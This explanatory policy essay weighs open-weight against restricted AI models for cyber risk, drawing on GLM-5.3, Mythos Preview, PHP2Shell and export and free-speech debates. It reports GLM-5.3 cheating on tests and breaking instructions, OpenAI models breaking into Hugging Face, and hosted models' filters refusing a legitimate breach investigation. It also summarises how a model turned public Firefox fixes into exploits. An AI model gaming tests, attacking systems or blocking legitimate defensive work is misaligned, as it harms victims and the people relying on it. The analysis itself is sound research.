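The sharpest disagreement is about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published on 28 August. In September, Fasano and colleagues compared it with Mythos Preview and concluded that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside Anthropic's control. Blanco's article on their analysis reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, open models caught up just under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview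 on 7 April.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if governments see open models as dangerous, so other testers' results matter. Those testers agree that GLM-5.3 is a large improvement, but they don't agree that it has caught up.

| Tester | Finding on GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| CAISI | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | More than twice its predecessor's ability to develop exploits |
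| Irregular, a security research company | Completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model, but still behind the leaders |
| Epoch AI | Level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier |

Fasano and colleagues quote the CAISI finding, which dates from 17 September. The Japanese result comes from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), and Irregular's result comes from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The Epoch AI estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

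An exploit test like the one Blanco describes starts from a known flaw, whereas Irregular's scenarios require a model to carry an attack through many stages. GLM-5.3 may therefore have nearly caught up at writing exploits while remaining weaker at running a whole operation. It was also less dependable. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it violated instructions in some of Irregular's other tests, which could be a nuisance to attackers as well as honest users.

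According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether models can make faulty programs crash, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Epoch AI already suspected in June that the leading models had reached CyberGym's practical maximum, so a small lead on it is weak evidence that one model is better.

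### What defenders did with the head start

Glasswing's partners reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and Epoch AI looked for the same effect in public records. Across 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview, newly catalogued flaws of high or critical severity were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

Some of that increase would have happened without Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, so companies were searching much harder than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

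The counts of discoveries do not show how often defenders fixed a flaw, and users installed the fix, before attackers had a comparable tool. A rise in catalogued flaws can be a good sign, since it may mean that defenders are finding old mistakes before criminals do. Measuring the benefit would require data on break-ins, the losses from them, and how long each flaw stayed open to attack.

### Lambert's case that an open Mythos would have been survivable

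Some people expected very serious harm if attackers got hold of Mythos Preview. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos because he expected it to give attackers previously unknown exploits for nearly all software. Anthropic was more guarded, writing that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe".

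On 6 October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that these fears had been exaggerated. He returned to the subject on 30 October, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reprints the original argument:

1. GLM-5.3 has the level of ability that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous.
2. Anyone had been able to download it for more than a month.
3. There was little public evidence that much had changed.
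4. So if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine".

Lambert expected an open Mythos to cause more security incidents, but he thought it would speed up an existing trend rather than bring a sudden jump in danger.

The first step is doubtful, because Irregular and Epoch AI both place GLM-5.3 behind the leading closed models. The last step has a bigger problem, because defenders had nearly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3, and used them to find and fix flaws. A quiet September could therefore mean that the model was less dangerous than people feared, or that the head start had worked. Lambert's evidence fits both explanations. Slow patching under Glasswing counts somewhat against the second, since many of the flaws reported by May were probably still open when GLM-5.3 came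 out.

A month is also a short time in which to judge, because attackers have to learn to use a new model and victims may take months to discover a break-in.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the attention to Mythos was misplaced. He thinks most criminal groups are not held back by any one task, such as writing exploits. A fairly capable model could help them at every stage of an attack, from breaking in to spreading through a victim's network, particularly if they run it on their own machines. If Saxe is right, the threshold at which models can cause damage is below Mythos Preview's level, open models passed it by June, and the lag measured on the hardest exploits matters less than it seems.

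In June, Epoch AI made a more moderate forecast than either side. It expected that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, successful attacks would increase greatly unless companies patched flaws much faster. The outcome therefore depends on the speed of patching, which came under strain in October.

### PHP2Shell and the October disclosures

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October, its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI's and Google's models.

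News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, amid fears that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

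Serious flaws in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, became public around the same time, and people began calling the month "Black October". PHP2Shell is poor evidence that open models caused a disaster, because the researchers who found its flaws used closed models and much of the early disruption came from organisations protecting themselves. It does show that disclosing a flaw can be disruptive even when few attackers exploit it.

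After these disclosures, Lambert still mostly stood by his argument, but wrote that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how people maintain software. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. He saw reports that the people who respond to attacks were overstretched as a sign that the system was working.

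He also mentioned a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. He did not treat it as strong evidence about AI, because thefts from cryptocurrency companies were common long before these models existed.

### Turning a published fix into an attack

Attackers can find a security flaw by comparing the code before and after it was fixed, then attack people who are still using the old version. Firefox's developers publish code changes before the finished update reaches users, and the time in between is called the patch gap. Finding flaws this way used to take considerable time and skill.

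In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use public security fixes to attack Firefox. They gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A victim only had to visit a web page for the page to be able to read files from their computer.

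Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. But the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, so a beginner could not simply repeat the work for $1,000. They spent a similar amount on Google Chrome without producing a successful attack.

To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 needed both the published fix and a second, unpublished vulnerability to get past the browser's other protections. The researchers reported that second flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October, so future attacks of this kind should be harder.

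In the experiment, hosting the open-weight model GLM-5.3 added no visible protection, even though it gave the hosting companies the opportunity to monitor its use. The researchers described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would, and no company that hosted the model for them, including Z.ai, refused a request or stepped in.

The patch gap complicates the benefit of restricting the best model to defenders, because every flaw they repair in public gives a clue to anyone with a good open model. If defenders find three times as many flaws but take as long as before to deliver the fixes, they also give attackers three times as many clues. Ament and colleagues advise software developers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them, and to shorten the time between testing an update and releasing it. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but GLM-5.3's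 fastest attack took only 12 hours.

Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. Lambert notes that a criminal would still have to set up the malicious page and get people to visit it.

### Why attackers' choice of model is hard to establish

Most well-documented cases of AI-assisted hacking involve hosted models such as Claude, because nobody keeps records of what people do with private copies. Suppose that 50 attackers use hosted models and another 50 use their own copies. If developers catch 25 of the first group and nobody can identify the models used by the second, the public record will contain 25 cases, all involving hosted models.

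The lack of attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 is therefore weak evidence that attackers aren't using it. It is somewhat better evidence that no disaster has occurred, because hospitals and power companies would notice if their systems failed, whichever model the attackers used. Investigators can sometimes recover an attacker's software from a victim's machines, and could record which model it called. If they published these records in a common format, outsiders could begin to see whether attackers switch to open models as the lag behind restricted models shrinks.

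### Whether China will keep allowing open releases

The leading open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, so how far open models lag in future depends heavily on what those companies choose to publish and what their government allows. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai says it wants open-source developers and smaller security teams to have advanced defensive tools, instead of leaving a few companies with closed models in control of them.

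Chinese start-ups also have commercial reasons to release open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that open releases bring them attention, investors and skilled staff. A chip shortage also makes it hard for them to serve many customers while training their next models, and customers who download a model can run it on their own machines. The Chinese government benefits when people abroad build on Chinese technology.

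Webster sees official policy as unsettled. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they evidently considered the risks acceptable. Webster thinks a threat to China's own computer systems might change their minds, but he doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches the country's internet closely.

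On 16 October, two months after Webster wrote, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes what the draft would cover.

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Deploying a restricted model overseas | Controlled |
| Letting people abroad use a model through a website, app or API | Not covered |
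| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| Exporting open-source technology | Simplified licensing |

The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

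The draft treats hosting a model for foreign users more leniently than giving them the model. Open releases could continue much as before if officials approved simplified licences quickly. But if officials used the licences to hold back the most capable models, Chinese developers would have to sell hosted access instead. The chip shortage would then limit how many foreign customers they could serve from China, and they would need approval to run a restricted model on machines abroad.

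Refusing to license new models would probably make open models take longer to catch up, because developers elsewhere would have to close a larger gap before publishing anything as capable. It would not affect GLM-5.3, which people around the world already have and can keep improving.

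## What restriction costs and who bears it

The formula for avoided harm combined all of legitimate users' losses into a single figure, b, but vetting and hosting cause different losses, and these fall on different people. A company can reduce the losses from vetting by admitting more people. This doesn't help a journalist who fears that a government will obtain the company's records, because everyone the company admits still sends requests to machines it controls.

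### Defenders outside the gate

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the safeguards on other hosted models then slowed the victim's investigation. Hugging Face's staff tried to use those hosted models to analyse the attack, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the models' filters blocked these requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

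The staff switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they reconstructed about 17,600 events, and that the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its vetted programme. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a reason to publicise the episode. If the company had joined a vetted programme earlier, it would probably have avoided the refusals, but it would still have had to send its credentials to someone else's machines.

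At first, few organisations had vetted access to the best models. S&P Global reports that JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the first 40 organisations in Project Glasswing. The United States has about 4,000 insured banks, according to Techvera. CX Today describes frustration among British financial firms. New Zealand's cybersecurity agency got access in June, but B2B News' *The gap is not theoretical anymore* argues that this access does nothing for ordinary business owners. FinDev Gateway (2026) raises the same concern about small lenders and mobile-money companies in developing countries.

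Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, make a good case for giving selected defenders early access. In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) point out that a defender must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in, so they want defenders to have the best models before attackers do. People without access can benefit too, because a repair to shared software protects everyone who installs it. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

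But repairs to shared software don't fix a small bank's own code. A bank that installs updates slowly may even be worse off, since a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Even small losses can matter. In the earlier example, the strict programme is worthwhile only if legitimate users lose less than $1.76 million a month in total. If 4,000 banks bore the whole loss, they would reach that limit at $440 each a month.

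### Gatekeepers that compete with their applicants

A security company that wants to use Mythos has to apply to Anthropic, which also sells security tools. Axios observes that success in cybersecurity used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, shares in several security firms fell sharply compared with the wider market. Aldasoro and colleagues report that many people took this as a sign that investors expected AI to make existing security products obsolete.

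There is little evidence that Anthropic has used vetting to shut out rivals. Its first partners included Google, which sells competing models, and the security company CrowdStrike. But both are large, and a small company that Anthropic turned away would have no law to rely on like the CREATES Act, which lets generic drug makers sue for samples of brand-name drugs.

A government can also favour large companies through its own rules. The White House completed its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models on 1 August 2026 and previewed it to selected technology companies. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from these conversations. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. In October, Conner still could not find out which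 models it covered, or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

A company that knows the rules can gather the evidence a review requires while it trains a model, but its competitors may learn what they need only when they are ready to launch. Officials may have good reason to keep some test questions secret, so that developers cannot train models to pass them, but that does not justify hiding which models need a review or how long it takes.

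### Studying a model from outside

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internals, alter it and repeat one another's experiments. AI Frontiers argues that this helps them find hidden faults, such as a tendency to insert backdoors into the code a model writes. Specialists can also adapt an open model to their own field. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 adapted versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Those counts reflect how much people experiment with open models, but they don't measure how much safer the experiments make them.

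People who test a closed model depend on what its developer allows. RUSI reports that some security researchers do not know what kind of access they have received. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but the code does not define the term. A developer can also change or withdraw a hosted model before another team has repeated a test.

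Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. In a July 2026 statement, he argued that tests before release should settle such questions. Restriction also takes less from outside researchers because they can usually download a nearly as capable open-weight model within months. They lose most when a fault appears only in the newest models, where faults could also do the most damage.

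### Privacy and political freedom

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI at the Human Rights Foundation, argues for private copies of AI models. A dissident who plans a protest with a hosted model leaves a record on a company's machines. Governments can request that record, and a spy or dishonest employee can steal it. Hosted models also usually require a bank card, which many people under authoritarian governments do not have.

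Vetting adds to the danger for a person hiding from the police, because Anthropic may ask applicants for a passport and a live selfie, and that person cannot safely provide either.

Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants that activists need. Activists also don't need a model that can write exploits to plan a protest. If developers withheld only their most dangerous models, activists could keep using the open models that already exist. His argument is therefore strong against a ban on all open weights but much weaker against a temporary restriction on a few models.

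Restriction could protect dissidents if it kept surveillance tools from the governments that persecute them. But it would do little against the largest of those governments, because they can train their own models.

### Countries that depend on foreign providers

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with the company, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic would give ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. A US order then led Anthropic to switch its models off. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the European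 Commission confirmed on 1 July that the offer had not yet led to effective access.

IAPP reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, so European officials had an alternative, though from another American company. A Commission spokesperson also said the EU would get access to Mythos if needed once its AI Office could begin enforcing the AI Act in August 2026. The Act lets officials evaluate a model, which is different from letting a power company use it every day to find flaws.

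Some countries are therefore preparing in case they lose access to foreign AI. The American research institute CNAS (2026) attributes much of the interest in national AI systems to unease about US policy. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, according to RUSI. The British research institute Chatham House considers foreign open models significantly better for such countries than foreign closed ones, but recognises that open models can still create dependence.

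The Centre for Future Generations warns that adopting Chinese open models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. It estimates that Europe has 5% to 6% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%. An article in Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised equipment that brought Chinese companies into Ethiopia's telephone network and that Ethiopia then found hard to do without.

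Both warnings are reasonable, but dependence on open weights causes trouble more slowly. If the publisher stopped releasing new models, a hospital could keep running the one it had, though that model would gradually fall behind and the hospital would still need replacement chips.

### Power that outsiders cannot check

AI Frontiers calls dependence on a few AI companies "digital feudalism". The power of those companies goes beyond what they can charge. A developer that privately runs a model like Mythos can learn of thousands of flaws in other people's software before anyone else does, and outsiders have to trust it to report them.

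Early government access provides some check on the developer, but also gives officials the same advantage. The voluntary reviews under the June executive order give American officials 30 days with a model before release. RUSI criticises the order for setting the threshold for these reviews in secret, whereas European officials rely on powers set out in a published law.

Amodei fears concentrated power too, but thinks the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian state trains in secret for its army and security services. Publishing the weights of American models would not reveal such a model. It would let outsiders examine the American ones, although government institutes in the United States and Britain already test many of them. Those institutes are a real check but mostly depend on developers' cooperation.

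### The industry letter of July 2026

On 20 July 2026, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese AI models. Four days later, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and IBM, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The companies also asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for shared data and testing tools.

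The signatories argued that open models lower prices, let customers keep control of their data, and give defenders abilities similar to those of attackers. They thought closed models could fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them would create single points of failure. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered versions are hard to trace.

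None of the original signatories of the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX joined over the weekend, and Amazon also signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Anthropic was the only leading American developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

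Amodei responded that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and saw little safety benefit in stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for three other measures:

- tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China;
- action against large-scale distillation;
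- mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

He agreed with much of the letter but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

Techdirt (2026) accused Amodei of opposing a ban while asking for conditions that would make good open models much harder to produce. It argued that tests would find dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, so acting against distillation would add nothing to safety and would only hold back cheaper competitors. It also warned that mandatory tests could become mere paperwork that only large companies could afford.

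The criticism of distillation is too strong. If imitation helps open models catch up, preventing it would keep them behind for longer and give defenders more time. How much time is uncertain, because imitation probably does not fully explain the progress of Chinese developers. Amodei would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities from testing. A small company with a highly capable open model would still have to pay for testing, unless a government covered the cost.

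Techdirt also argued that flaws in open-source software have historically been fixed faster because more people can see them. That is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect models, but a weaker one for publishing the most dangerous weights, because attackers can keep using the unrepaired version.

AI Frontiers too would accept outside tests before release, with the results sent to government institutes. It would keep publication as the default and restrict a model only if less burdensome measures could not make the risk acceptable. Amodei's statement does not specify what should happen to a model that fails its tests, so the two positions may be closer than they appear in the public quarrel.

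Companies on both sides have commercial interests that match their arguments. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Gladstein notes that it has also acquired Hugging Face. Microsoft and Amazon rent out machines on which customers can run open models. Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, but they gave up little by signing the letter because it did not commit anyone to publish weights.

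Anthropic sells hosted access and publishes no weights. The White House has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using Fable to train Kimi K3, so action against distillation would hinder one of Anthropic's direct competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of trying to "kneecap open source".

The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* pointed out that Anthropic had made a similar argument when the government restricted its own models in June. About 100 security leaders supported the company, complaining that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". But Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it controlled, not to hand out copies, so its position is consistent and also profitable for the company.

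### Whether model weights are speech

A US law requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech from government restriction. A company that decides for itself whom to serve does not raise this problem.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that nobody writes the weights or can read them. On this view, the government restricts weights because of what they do, so courts should apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would need a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and could not burden speech much more than that interest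 required. Preventing mass deaths would easily count as a substantial interest.

Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a good claim to be "pure speech". Restrictions on them would then face strict scrutiny, a much harder test for a government to pass. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, focuses on models' answers. He relies on people's right to receive information and on developers' right to make editorial choices, such as what to include in the training data. If courts accepted his argument, it would also limit what a government could ban from a hosted model's answers.

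The claim that weights are instructions seems stronger for a rule aimed at a measured ability, such as breaking into computers, than for one aimed at political opinions. The courts have not settled the question. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks past rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path for regulating open-weight models.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Such protections normally include clear standards, a prompt decision, court review and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. They would also help developers who want to know the rules. A compulsory version of the White House framework would have difficulty providing them while its threshold remained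 secret.

### Remedies for unfair gates

Developers have tried some of the proposed remedies, but they have published little about the results.

| Remedy | What people have tried | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anthropic and OpenAI publish requirements for security access | Many more people can apply, but nobody knows the rejection rates |
| Appeals | Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days | The same company decides again |
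| Time limits | Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks | It published on schedule |
| Independent gatekeepers | Health-data archives vet researchers; the US government helps review Anthropic's top tier | No independent body runs access to a leading AI model |
| Subsidised access | OpenAI and Anthropic offer credits | Large promises, but little evidence about small organisations |
| Researcher programmes | Anthropic invites reports of jailbreaks | Outsiders can report faults but do not get the weights |

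Published criteria have helped the most so far, because applicants no longer need an invitation. Publishing rejection rates would be an easy next step, and a much higher rate for small firms or foreign applicants would be a reason to investigate.

Reapplying does not help an applicant that suspects Anthropic rejected it for being a competitor, so an appeal to a reviewer outside the company would be much more useful. The reviewer could see confidential evidence without sharing it with the applicant.

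An independent gatekeeper would go further by taking the first decision away from the seller. It could be slow, and it would need security information that governments rarely share. RUSI suggests developing common standards through existing groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It accepts that this would take time and proposes starting with basic disclosure rules. Small companies would need real influence over these standards, because otherwise the largest developers would write them for their competitors.

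Time limits would stop a restriction from outlasting its purpose. Suppose a developer vets users for 12 months, but an equivalent open model appears after five. For the other seven months, legitimate users would still have to go through vetting, while attackers could download the open model. The developer could instead commit to reviewing the restriction every three months and whenever independent testers find that an open model has caught up.

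Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a firm may spend too little on finding flaws because others get much of the benefit, which is a sound economic reason for subsidies. But credits do not provide staff to fix the flaws. Paying a shared team to repair software that many small organisations use could protect more of them for the same money.

Hugging Face's experience suggests another remedy, emergency access. Even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier is too slow for a company whose attacker is still inside its network. Developers could approve professional incident responders in advance, and national cybersecurity agencies could vouch for victims who had not applied.

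Better vetting cannot remove the risk that a foreign government will cut off a hosted service. ORF Middle East, a research institute, advises middle-sized countries to build their AI policies around the ability to leave a provider. The Stack reports that Hugging Face, after its breach, similarly advised defenders to have a capable model of their own available. For most defenders, that would mean an open-weight model some months behind the best hosted ones.
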